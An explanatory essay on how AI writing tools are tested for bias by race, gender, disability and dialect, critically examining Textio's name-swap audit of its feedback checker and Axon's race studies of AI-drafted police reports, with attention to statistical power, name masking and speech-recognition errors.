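# Testing AI writing tools for bias by race, gender, disability and dialect, and what would show that a bias has been reduced

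## What a bias test of a writing tool measures

An AI writing tool is software that uses a language model to draft, complete, correct, summarise or comment on text for a user. Office workers use these tools for email and performance reviews, police officers for incident reports, and teachers for comments on essays. The vendor, the company that sells the tool, may build it on another company's language model. Language models learn from large collections of human writing and can reproduce the prejudices in it, including those about race, gender, disability and dialect. A bias test is meant to measure whether a particular tool does this, and how much.

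Suppose a manager types notes into a writing aid and asks for a paragraph for an annual review. The notes say that Keisha hit her sales target in three of four quarters, that clients like her, and that she interrupts people in meetings. The aid returns a paragraph that praises the sales figures and adds that Keisha "can come across as abrasive". The manager then changes only the name, from "Keisha" to "Claire", and runs the notes again. The new paragraph calls Claire "direct" and suggests that she leave more room for colleagues.

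The two sets of notes are a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for a marker of group membership. Here the marker is a first name that Americans tend to associate with Black or with white women. If the gap between the outputs keeps recurring, the tool shows differential treatment, meaning it behaves differently for people of different groups when nothing relevant to the task differs.

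Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same notes about Keisha might yield "abrasive" on one run and "direct" on the next. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that, even on questions with a right answer, two runs of the same question through a chat product were both right or both wrong only about 95 per cent of the time. A difference within one pair therefore proves very little, and a serious test needs many notes and repeated runs.

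Labour economists used the method on employers before anyone used it on chatbots. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. The callback rate was 50 per cent higher for applications under names like Emily or Greg than for those under names like Lakisha or Jamal.

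The condition that nothing relevant differs matters because a good tool should sometimes treat people differently. If the manager asks for a plan for a team outing and the notes mention that Keisha uses a wheelchair, a good draft will bring up step-free access. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating groups identically, when some differences in treatment are legitimate. Testers usually avoid this problem by picking tasks where group membership is irrelevant. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models for salary advice in prompts that already gave the job, city, education and experience, so race was not a legitimate factor in the answer. The review of Keisha is a similarly easy case, since her name has no bearing on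 how often she interrupts people.

### The user and the person described

When a manager uses a writing aid and it describes Keisha more harshly than Claire, it is treating a third person differently. The aid could also treat its user differently, since the product may well know the manager's name from the account. For example, given the same notes, it might produce less detailed or less accurate drafts for a manager called Lakisha than for one called Emily.

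Eloundou and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and fairness towards people whom a system ranks or evaluates "third-person fairness". One exchange can involve both, as in their example of Lakisha using a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. A test that swaps only the user's name does not measure how the tool describes other people, so a vendor that reports only this test has not shown whether the tool writes fair performance reviews. A user also has a better chance of noticing a problem because she reads the draft, though she cannot know what the tool would have written for somebody else. The employee being reviewed sees only the finished review, if she sees it at all.

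### The layers of a product

Several layers lie between the manager's notes and Keisha's personnel file, and each can add or remove a difference between groups. The base model generates the words. Its developer gives it standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, and the vendor adds more, perhaps to keep the tone constructive and avoid remarks on personality. Filters may block or rewrite some outputs. The interface determines what the model receives along with the notes, such as the employee's job title or last year's review. The manager may then edit the draft.

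An instruction to avoid remarks on personality might remove "abrasive" from Keisha's paragraph, but a filter for offensive words would not. If the interface attaches last year's review, an earlier manager's prejudice could influence this year's draft, and a test that gave the model only the notes would not detect this.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about a person's group, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Users cannot normally read the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues point out that, depending on how many companies have contributed instructions, no single party may be well placed to know all of them.

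Wang and colleagues compared chat products with the models underneath by sending identical questions to each product and, through the API (the connection that lets other software query a model directly), to the closest matching model. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for reliance on social stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8 against 91.5 per cent. In the chat product, GPT 5.3 Instant scored better, 93.9 against 90.8 per cent. Adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompts to the API queries barely narrowed the accuracy gaps across the benchmarks. The researchers could not confirm that each chat product ran exactly the model they had matched it with, so part of the gap may come from the model itself, but this hardly matters to a buyer, who cannot confirm it either.

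A vendor that cites the bias score of its base model has evidence about only one component of its tool. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, draw on a distinction between model audits, which examine the language model, and application audits, which examine the product people use. An application audit can find a difference without showing which layer of the product caused it. Its results also go out of date, because companies often change models without announcing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes even a model identified by name as "a moving target" for evaluators.

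### Dataset tests and outcome tests

A dataset test runs the tool on a prepared set of texts and compares its outputs between groups. For the performance review, a tester might write two hundred sets of notes, run each one under both names, and count how often Keisha and Claire each get the harsher wording. The result describes the text the tool produces. The test is easy to run, and anyone with access to the tool can repeat it. Because the notes are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the swapped marker.

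An outcome test measures what happens to people in different groups, or what decisions are made about them, when the tool is in use. Here the tester would compare the ratings, raises and promotions that followed reviews written with the aid with those that followed reviews written without it, because the company may have underrated employees with names like Keisha for years before it bought the software. Real employees differ in jobs, managers and records, so unless the aid is assigned to managers at random, a change in the gap between groups could have some other cause. In a more modest version, the tester recruits managers for an experiment, gives each of them one of the two drafts and asks for a rating. This measures a decision, but not one that affects a real employee's pay.

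The two kinds of test can disagree without either being wrong. If managers always strike out "abrasive", a dataset test will show a difference that never appears in anyone's file. A dataset test can also miss a difference, since the drafts might be equally critical of both women while managers soften the criticism of Claire and leave Keisha's as it stands. An outcome test confined to pay would miss an insulting review of Keisha that didn't affect her pay. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats measurements on the model alone as preliminary, since harms can take another form once people act on the output.

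A pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that tests with fixed prompts and tests with real users can produce quite different results, although it studied general reliability and not bias. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how NIST tested applications with pre-defined prompts and also with people doing realistic tasks. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, one meal-planning application scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts and 2.80 with people (NIST, 2025). An application for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.29 with the fixed prompts and 4.29 with people. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were eight fixed prompts for the first application and three for the second. The tests with people were also not full outcome tests, because they scored conversations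 and users' impressions and did not follow anyone afterwards.

Economists use "outcome test" in a different sense, which goes back to Gary Becker, for a way of inferring discrimination from the success rates of decisions. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank may have been lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show how this inference can fail. In their example, a bank holds everyone to the same standard, but 71 per cent of borrowers in one group repay against 64 per cent in the other because the groups contain different mixes of risk. An outcome test of a writing aid records what happened to Keisha and Claire directly, without any such inference.

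### How a test signals group membership

A tester cannot give a language model a person's race directly, so the test needs a proxy, something that stands in for group membership. Every proxy in common use signals other things besides membership or fails to signal membership to the model.

First names are the usual proxy for race, but they also suggest social class, and some are rarer than others. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a name swap as changing race, status and familiarity together, so a harsher review for Keisha might partly reflect what the model associates with class. A name can also signal race too weakly. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with names typical of Black Americans, it answered "Black" in 9 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the list. A model's stated guess is imperfect evidence of what drives its other answers. Still, if a tool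 shows no difference between Keisha and Claire, it may treat Black and white employees alike, or the names may not have signalled race to it.

Pronouns mark gender fairly clearly when the text is about somebody else, but they are of little use for marking the gender of the user, who writes "I". A test that swaps only "she" and "he" also leaves out people who use neither.

Stated labels, such as "I am autistic" or "the employee is Black", remove most of the ambiguity but can make a test less realistic, since few managers would put the second phrase in a review. A label can also be read as a request to tailor the response. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, found that models more often advised users to skip social events after they disclosed autism. Some of the autistic people they interviewed considered such advice supportive, and others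 found it infantilising. A counterfactual pair can establish that the advice changed, but deciding whether the disclosure was relevant to the task requires a separate judgement, on which the people concerned may disagree.

A test can signal a writer's group through the writing itself, as tests for dialect bias usually do. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, spoken by many Black Americans. A manager who writes "she be interrupting people" is reporting a habit, which AAE marks with "be". Testers compare such text with the same content in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and offices expect. Dialect is a loose proxy for race, since many Black Americans do not speak AAE and some of its speakers are not Black. The comparison is a more direct test of how a tool handles the dialect, provided that only the dialect changes,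 which is difficult to arrange. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of paired tweets from earlier dialect research, in which paid workers had rewritten AAE tweets in SAE. The rewriting made the tweets more formal, and in more than a tenth of the pairs the AAE version contained more swear words. The swearing, rather than the dialect, might therefore explain a model's worse response to the AAE tweets. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) instead alters only a few grammatical features of each prompt where it can, which keeps the content the same but produces text that no native speaker wrote.

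Disability can show in writing too, but it is hard to know which texts disabled people wrote. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, a study of software that flags AI-generated text, Chambers and Kelley (2026) sorted Reddit posts by whether they came from forums for autistic people. They call the group from those forums "likely-autistic" and acknowledge that the sorting is uncertain.

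The result of a bias test can depend on which proxy for race it uses. Tonneau and colleagues signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated labels, using the same questions for each. They estimate that a test using only one of these signals would show a racial difference in the opposite direction from the one most signals show about a third of the time. They recommend using several signals and reporting each separately. A vendor's statement that its tool shows "no racial bias" is hard to interpret until the vendor says how the test indicated race.

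### Repairs and testers

When a test finds a difference, the vendor may attempt a mitigation, which is a change to the tool meant to reduce a measured bias. A mitigation can act on any layer, from retraining the model to adding a line to the system prompt. Google's practical lesson *Product Fairness Testing for Developers* suggests one of the simplest, which is to search a dataset for group terms combined with negative or stereotyped words and delete the matches. The lesson warns that its list of sensitive characteristics is centred on the United States. After the deletion, a second search with the same list will find nothing, but anything the list omitted will still be in the dataset.

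An evaluator is independent if the vendor does not control their choice of test, their access to the tool or the publication of their results. Independence does not guarantee full access. External testers often have only what Harvey and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send text to the product and read what comes back, but cannot inspect the layers in between.

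## Textio's test of its feedback checker with swapped names and pronouns

Textio, a US company, sells software that checks what managers write about their staff. If a manager writes that Keisha "can come across as abrasive", the software should highlight the phrase as a comment on her personality rather than her work. Bias in the checker would show up as a difference in its mistakes between groups of employees. If it caught "abrasive" in Claire's review but missed it in Keisha's, only Claire's manager would be prompted to rewrite the phrase.

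Textio tested for such differences in 2024 and published the method and results in *Building Responsible AI at Textio*. The company designed, ran and wrote up the test itself, so it was not independent. But Textio gave its formulas, sample sizes, accuracy figures and p-values, which are enough for an outsider to check the conclusion.

### The phrases and the names

The test covered three models, which look for discriminatory language, insults and comments on personality. For each model, Textio assembled about 200 phrases with the help of generative AI and human writers. The model should highlight roughly half of them. For example, the personality model should highlight "Edward's bubbly nature makes him a good teammate", but not a sentence about Edward buying bubbly sodas. A person classified every phrase. The phrases came from outside the training data, and Textio did not run them through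 the checker beforehand, so it could not favour phrases the checker already handled well.

Textio replaced the names and pronouns with placeholders, then filled them in several ways. For gender, each phrase had male, female and neutral versions, with matching names and the pronouns "he", "she" or "they". For race, each phrase had Asian, Black, Hispanic and white versions that differed only in the name. This extends the counterfactual pair to three or four versions, and it is a good design for the purpose because each phrase is compared with other versions of itself.

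The choice of names was weaker. Textio assigned each name to the racial group most common among people with that name in the voter files of six Southern states, and it mentions no minimum share. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) used a name only if more than 75 per cent of people with it reported the same group. Textio called a name gender-neutral if a statistical test did not show that unequal numbers of men and women had it. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a name recorded for only five people, all women, would count as neutral because five people are too few to rule out chance, while a name shared by 100,000 people, 51 per cent of them women, would not count as neutral.

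The test also relies on the assumption that the right answer never depends on whom the phrase describes. That is reasonable for "bubbly" but less obvious for discriminatory language. "Speaks English surprisingly well" may be a slight when the employee is called María and only odd when he is called Edward. A checker that highlighted the phrase only for María would score worse on Textio's test, though a careful human reader might make the same distinction.

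### Cochran's Q and the results

For every version of every phrase, Textio recorded a 1 if the checker classified it correctly and a 0 if it did not. This gives a table with one row per phrase and one column per group. Cochran's Q tests whether the column totals differ by more than chance would explain.

A phrase that gets the same result in every version drops out of the calculation because it shows no difference between the groups. With three versions, Q is the sum of the squared gaps between each pair of column totals, divided by the number of phrases whose result changed between versions. Q is small if the changes favour each group about equally, because the totals stay close together, and large if most of the changes favour one group. The p-value is the probability of a Q at least this large if the group markers made no systematic difference, and Textio treated a p-value below 0.05 as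 evidence of bias.

| Category | Phrases | Male | Female | Neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 203 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Discriminatory | 201 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Insulting | 201 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

| Category | Phrases | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 203 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
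| Discriminatory | 201 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Insulting | 201 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, and the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.64. Textio reported no evidence of gender or racial bias in the three models.

### No difference found, and no difference

That conclusion is correct as a description of the p-values, but it does not show that the checker treats the groups alike. A high p-value means the results are compatible with no difference, and they may be just as compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

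The size of the gap that Textio's test could miss depends on the number of phrases and on how often swapping the names and pronouns changes the result. When a test compares two groups on the same phrases, the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap in accuracy is roughly 1.96 × √(d/n), where n is the number of phrases and d is the share of them on which the two groups' results differ. Textio did not publish d. With 201 phrases, the margin is 3.1 percentage points if d was 0.05 and 4.4 if it was 0.10. The test could therefore show no gap even if the checker was three or four points less accurate for one group. If the test phrases are representative, that would mean 30 or 40 extra mistakes in every thousand phrases about that group.

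For gender, the published figures allow a closer estimate. In the discriminatory category, a p-value of 0.16 corresponds to a Q of about 3.7. Only one set of whole numbers fits both this and the rounded accuracies. In that set, the checker got 156 phrases right in the female version and 152 and 153 in the other two, and its result changed between versions for seven phrases. The squared differences between those three counts add up to 26 (16 + 9 + 1), and dividing by the seven changed phrases gives 3.7. The same method gives six changed phrases for personality, and either nine or twenty for insults.

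The gender markers seldom altered the result, which is to the checker's credit. But the verdict on discriminatory language depends on only the seven phrases whose results changed. The checker did better on the female version than on the male one by three or four phrases, or 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The interval for that difference runs from about one point in the other direction to more than four points. If the female total had been 157 instead of 156, with the same seven phrases changing, Q would have been 6.0 and the p-value just under 0.05. By its own rule, Textio would then have had to report evidence of bias. Textio defended its sample size by noting that a statistics handbook recommends at least ten observations and that it had over 200, but phrases whose results never change don't affect the test statistic.

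One row of the race results is inconsistent. Textio reports four accuracies of 0.76 on 203 phrases, with a p-value of 0.30. Accuracies that all round to 0.76 can differ by at most one phrase, so the p-value cannot be below about 0.39. The most likely explanation is a rounding or copying error. The inconsistency is also a reason to treat the reconstructed counts as approximate.

Other auditors have also had trouble getting precise results. Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* summarises a study of models that assess job applicants, in which a widely used auditing ratio gave results too imprecise for strong conclusions. The researchers then changed only the names and pronouns in otherwise identical applications, much as Textio did with its phrases, and found subtle disparities. Pairing makes a test more sensitive, but the test still needs enough material. To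 support a claim of no difference, Textio would have had to use what statisticians call equivalence testing, which means setting in advance the largest gap it considered negligible and showing that the whole interval fell within that limit.

Textio's marketing claims much more than its statistics support. On a page for customers, the company promises that "Results are bias-free" and says that a feature called Textio Verified removes bias from the output of language models. The 2024 test did not include that feature, and even for the three models it did include, six p-values above 0.05 do not show that the results are free of bias.

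### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that have different consequences for the employee. The checker can highlight a harmless phrase (a false positive), which takes a moment of the manager's time and may lead them to remove a useful comment. It can also miss a problematic phrase (a false negative), which then stays in the review.

Suppose a test has 200 phrases about each of two groups, and half of each set is problematic. For the first group, the checker wrongly highlights 10 harmless phrases and misses 38 problematic ones. For the second, it wrongly highlights 38 and misses 10. It makes 48 mistakes for each group, so its accuracy is 0.76 for both, close to the figures in Textio's tables. Yet people in the first group would receive almost four times as many problematic phrases that the checker missed.

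Textio gave formulas for the false positive and false negative rates in its report but published only accuracy. It must have had both rates, because calculating accuracy requires knowing which answers were right. In the gender tests for personality and discriminatory language, a reversal as extreme as the one above cannot have happened, because at least 56 phrases would have had to change and only six or seven did. The miss rate could still have differed by a few points. The race figures are not enough to determine how many phrases changed.

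Even if the checker misses the same share of problematic comments for every group, more can get past it for a group that receives more of them to begin with. Textio's *New Research Reveals High Performers at Work Get the Lowest Quality Feedback* reports that 38 per cent of the feedback that high-performing women receive is problematic. If the checker misses 24 per cent of problematic comments whoever the employee is, it would miss about 91 in every thousand comments about these women, compared with 60 in every thousand for a group whose feedback is problematic 25 per cent of the time. That imbalance starts with the managers, not the software, and a test on balanced phrases cannot detect it.

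Equal accuracy across groups is also little evidence that the tool works well. A checker that highlighted every phrase would score 0.50 for every group and pass a bias test. Textio's models did much better, but they still misjudged about one phrase in four.

### Masking names

Textio's main safeguard while the product is running is to hide names from the model so that they cannot affect its output. Software that recognises names replaces them before the text reaches the model. In an example from Textio's *What it takes to develop AI responsibly*, "Sally is a bubbly person" becomes "PERSON is a bubbly person".

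Textio does not state whether the masking was on during the 2024 test. The four versions of each phrase in the race test differed only in the name, so with perfect masking the checker would have received the same text four times. But in the insulting category it scored 0.71 with Asian names and 0.73 with the others. Either the masking was off, it missed some names, or the checker gives different answers to the same text on different runs. If the masking was off, Textio tested the product without a protection that customers have. But if it was on, the race test mostly measured how well the masking worked, and the gender test measured little besides the effect of the pronouns.

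Masking can work well when the name is the main clue. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five language models on Japanese résumés and found that they favoured female candidates. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but telling the models to ignore names and gender did not eliminate it. This is a good reason for vendors to choose masking over such an instruction.

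Its success depends on finding the names, and software finds some groups' names more reliably than others. Mansfield and colleagues put thousands of names into 32 templates taken from customer service chats and ran them through masking tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Among first names matched for how common they are in the United States, Google's tool missed 51.2 per cent of those typical of Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6 per cent of those typical of white people. The pattern varied by tool and dataset, and on one set of names Amazon's tool did slightly better with Black names than with white ones. The tools had particular trouble with names that are also ordinary words or places, and this too differed between groups. Averaged over the three tools, the miss rate for Georgia, a typically white name in their data, was 25 per cent lower than for Egypt, a typically Black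 one.

Those tools date from 2022, and language models have since taken over some of this work. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. The models recognised 20 to 40 per cent fewer of these than of common American names, although newer models generally did better. If a masking tool hides the name Georgia but misses the name Egypt, the checker receives a placeholder for one woman and a name that signals race for the other, so masking could introduce differential treatment while trying to remove it. Textio does not report how often its own masking misses names.

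Even perfect masking of names leaves other clues. "PERSON's bubbly nature makes her a good teammate" still reveals gender, and English performance reviews are full of pronouns. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the languages listed in anonymised résumés from Singapore were enough for a model to infer a candidate's ethnicity, and that hobbies and activities helped it infer gender. Writing style may also be a clue. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Johns Hopkins study in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women.

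Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, measured how much information about race remains in police reports after redaction. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a narrative without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. The researchers, who built software for this task, used a language model to extract possible clues from 1,445 reports and trained a statistical model to predict from them whether the arrested person was white. The score is the chance that the model correctly ranks a pair of reports from the same county, one about a white person and one about a non-white person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With all the information, the score was 0.821. Removing the items California requires lowered it to 0.702, and also removing locations and further physical details lowered it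 to 0.627. These scores assume that the redaction works perfectly. A performance review probably contains fewer such clues than a police report, but it may well mention maternity leave or a network for Black employees.

Textio says it retests its text-generating features after masking, in case pronouns or other wording still lead to biased output. That is the right precaution, but the 2024 report gives results only for models that highlight text, not for the features that generate it.

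### Retraining and later evidence

Textio says in a footnote to its accuracy tables that it was retraining the models "with mismatched cases to achieve parity between groups". The mismatched cases are presumably the phrases whose result changed with the name or pronoun. Fixing them is sensible, but once the checker has trained on them, they can no longer show whether it has improved in general, because it may have learned only the right answers to those phrases. Evidence of general improvement would have to come from a held-out set, test material that Textio had not used to build, tune or repair the checker. The published figures also describe a version of the models that Textio was already replacing.

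Walia and colleagues faced the same difficulty. When they first checked their redaction software, it left some race-related information in 30.0 per cent of narratives. After they studied the failures and rewrote the instructions, the figure fell to 6.7 per cent. They warn that the second figure may be too low because they used the same narratives to find the errors and to measure the improvement.

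Textio said in its report that it audits its AI every year and tests for bias after large updates. Its research page lists the report on the 2024 test but no later bias evaluation. In March 2026 Textio launched another product, Lavalier, a system for structured job interviews. The company says its real-time guidance combines over 30 models, but the published test covered three.

The test varied only gender and race. Textio has extended its guidance to ableist language, but it didn't test any phrase with and without a mention of disability, so the results don't show whether the checker handles "Keisha, who is deaf, rarely speaks up in meetings" as well as the same sentence without "who is deaf." Textio also didn't compare dialects. A manager who writes "she be interrupting people" might get more false alarms or fewer warranted warnings than one who writes the same thing in Standard American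 English.

No managers took part in the test either. Textio assumes that better highlights lead to better feedback, but a highlight helps Keisha only if her manager rewrites the sentence. Textio already tracks how often users remove highlighted phrases and accept suggestions, to check whether its models are getting worse. If it broke those rates down by the race and gender of the employee under review, it could see whether managers act on a warning in Claire's review more often than on the same warning in Keisha's.

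## Axon's test of AI-drafted police reports with the suspect's race changed

Software that drafts police reports has to record a suspect's race without letting it affect the rest of the account. If a witness says that a Black man with short hair took her purse, the report has to include that description. Textio can more easily hide an employee's name from its checker, because the name rarely matters to a comment on her work.

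The best-known software of this kind is Draft One, from Axon, the US company that makes Tasers and dominates the police body camera market. Axon introduced it in 2024 and tested it for racial bias by changing the suspect's race in transcripts and comparing the resulting drafts. More depends on a police report than on a performance review. It is often the only official account of an incident, as Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, and it influences charges, pretrial detention and plea bargains.

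### From body camera to report

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads its audio to Axon's evidence system, where speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can select one or more recordings and enter the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The software suggests details to add, which the officer can type or dictate. A language model then turns all this into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words. In 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions from Axon on what a good report contains, according to a critical American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) paper, *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024).

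Fortune (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who had his draft in eight seconds. It included the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. Draft One uses only the camera's audio, so it leaves bracketed gaps for things nobody said aloud, such as how the officer measured a driver's speed.

The officer fills the gaps in the draft, edits it and signs a statement that it is accurate. A department can require officers to change at least 10 to 40 per cent of the words. It can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting. Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, but Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most departments then using it had turned it on for all incidents.

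Racial bias could enter through the transcription, the language model or the officer's edits. Axon's race studies tested only the language model's part.

### The two race studies

Axon announced both studies in *Examining Quality and Bias* (April 2024). For the first, it used 382 sample reports and made five versions of each transcript, which differed only in the word for the suspect's race: Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or a neutral control. It then compared the drafts on whether they agreed with the transcript (consistency), whether they contained all its relevant facts (completeness), and how many incriminating words they used about the suspect, such as "fled" instead of "left" or "punched" instead of "pushed". Axon found no statistically significant difference between the races on any of the three measures.

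The design has several strengths. It compares drafts about the same incident, and the word that changes states the suspect's race, so the test doesn't rely on a first name to signal it. Axon also says it had turned off the model's "creativity", which probably means it set the model to vary its wording as little as possible. That would make a difference between two drafts less likely to be due to chance.

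Unlike Textio, Axon published only its conclusion. It gave no scores, p-values or margins of error, and did not say whether people or software judged the drafts. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equal treatment, for the same reasons as in Textio's test, and without those figures readers cannot work out how large a difference Axon's test might have missed. Axon also did not publish the full list of incriminating words. If the list consisted mainly of words like "fled" and "punched", the test would not have detected that drafts called Black suspects "agitated" or "evasive" more often.

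In the second study, nobody mentioned the suspect's race in the transcript. Axon took the race from a field in the report form and compared drafts about suspects of different races on the same three measures. It wanted to see whether indirect clues, such as the location or people's choice of words, affected the drafts. Again Axon found no significant difference.

This study is closer to ordinary police work but much less sensitive, because the drafts about Black and white suspects describe different incidents. If 100 reports concerned Black suspects and 150 concerned white suspects, and a fifth of all drafts left out a relevant fact, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups would be about plus or minus ten percentage points. Differences between the incidents could also hide a bias, for instance if the white suspects had committed more violent offences.

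It is also unclear why Axon gives the same figure of 382 reports for both studies, when one needed transcripts that stated the suspect's race and the other needed transcripts that did not. Perhaps the company added mentions of race to the transcripts for one study or removed them for the other.

Axon promised "more detailed reports" on both studies, but it does not appear to have published them in the two and a half years since. In a 2025 product card, *Draft One*, Axon advertises that it "rigorously evaluated" the software for racial bias.

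Draft One has also changed. When officers use it inside Axon's own records system, it now draws on what they have already entered in the report's other fields. If race is one of those fields, the model may receive it even when nobody said it aloud, and the second study's separation of form from transcript no longer applies.

### Speech recognition errors

Both studies treated the transcript as accurate. In the race swap, all five versions came from the same transcript, so any mistakes in it were the same for every race. In the second study, a transcript might well have contained more mistakes when the speakers were Black, but a draft that repeated a mistake would still have scored as consistent and complete.

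A witness might say of a suspect "he be comin' here", which in African American English means that he comes regularly. Speech recognition software can transcribe "be comin'" as "became", an error that *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites from earlier research. A language model might then change "he became here" to "he came here", and the report would describe one visit instead of a habit. Changing the suspect from Black to white in the finished transcript could not reveal this error, because both versions would contain it.

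Researchers measure such mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Mojarad and Tang describe a 2020 evaluation of five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances, in which the rate was roughly twice as high for AAE speakers. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, describes higher error rates for these speakers as a consistent finding.

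*Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not shrink steadily with newer systems. Some new generations did much worse than the one before, with error rates up to 65 percentage points higher. These results cover minority accents in general, not AAE alone.

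In their own experiment, published in November 2026, Mojarad and Tang ran five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. They looked at two features of African American English, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "She happy") and shortening a group of consonants at the end of a word (so that "test" becomes "tes'"). The missing verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mainly affected the word it was in. When both occurred, their effects added up. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer mistakes overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature, which helps explain why the problem persists. A vendor therefore cannot assume that upgrading its speech recognition will remove the disadvantage.

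The recordings in that experiment were interviews, which are easier to transcribe than street arrests. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that OpenAI's Whisper transcribed body-camera footage of routine traffic stops well, but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes.

Axon's race studies include no error rates for the company's transcription, so the size of the gap in Draft One is unknown. Axon's user guide says transcripts can contain misheard words and advises officers to repeat what members of the public tell them, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best. This should help when the officer has understood the speaker, but an officer who has misunderstood will record the mistake more clearly than the original words.

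Testing this part of the product would require audio. *FairLENS* (2024), a study of fairness in speech recognition for law enforcement, shows one way to collect it. Speakers were asked to describe a car accident as if talking to an officer, with street names, speed limits and damage, and the researchers grouped the recordings by demographic characteristics. Axon could run similar recordings through the whole product and compare each draft with what the speaker said.

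Axon relies on officers to correct the software's errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers tried to correct prewritten reports containing deliberate errors. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI-generated text and were not working on real cases, so they might do better on the job. However, an officer who misheard a witness at the scene is unlikely to notice that the software also transcribed her words incorrectly.

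### Studies of quality and speed

Axon published far more detail about another study, which compared the quality of reports written with and without Draft One. The company presented it alongside the race studies, but it did not test race. According to Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, officers wrote 59 reports alone and edited AI drafts for another 59. Twenty-four outside experts rated the reports without knowing how each had been produced, with two experts scoring each report from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

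| Quality | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Axon gave a margin of 0.25 points for its claim that Draft One's reports were as good as the officers' own. A claim of no racial difference needs the same kind of margin, but Axon did not report one in its race studies.

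The experts rated each report by itself, so a high neutrality score is weak evidence that the suspect's race made no difference. If reports about Black suspects were slightly harsher than comparable reports about white suspects, each one could still look neutral to its readers. To detect the pattern, Axon would have had to break down the scores by the suspect's race.

Axon also promotes the finding that reports written with Draft One scored 0.76 for "very active" words about suspects, such as "run", against 1.9 for reports by officers alone. Axon suggests that this wording may better respect the presumption of innocence. But if the score had fallen to 0.5 for white suspects and 1.0 for Black suspects, the average would be about the same and the software would have introduced a racial gap. The score may also be lower simply because Draft One does not use video, so a word like "run" is likely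 to appear only if someone says it or the officer adds it.

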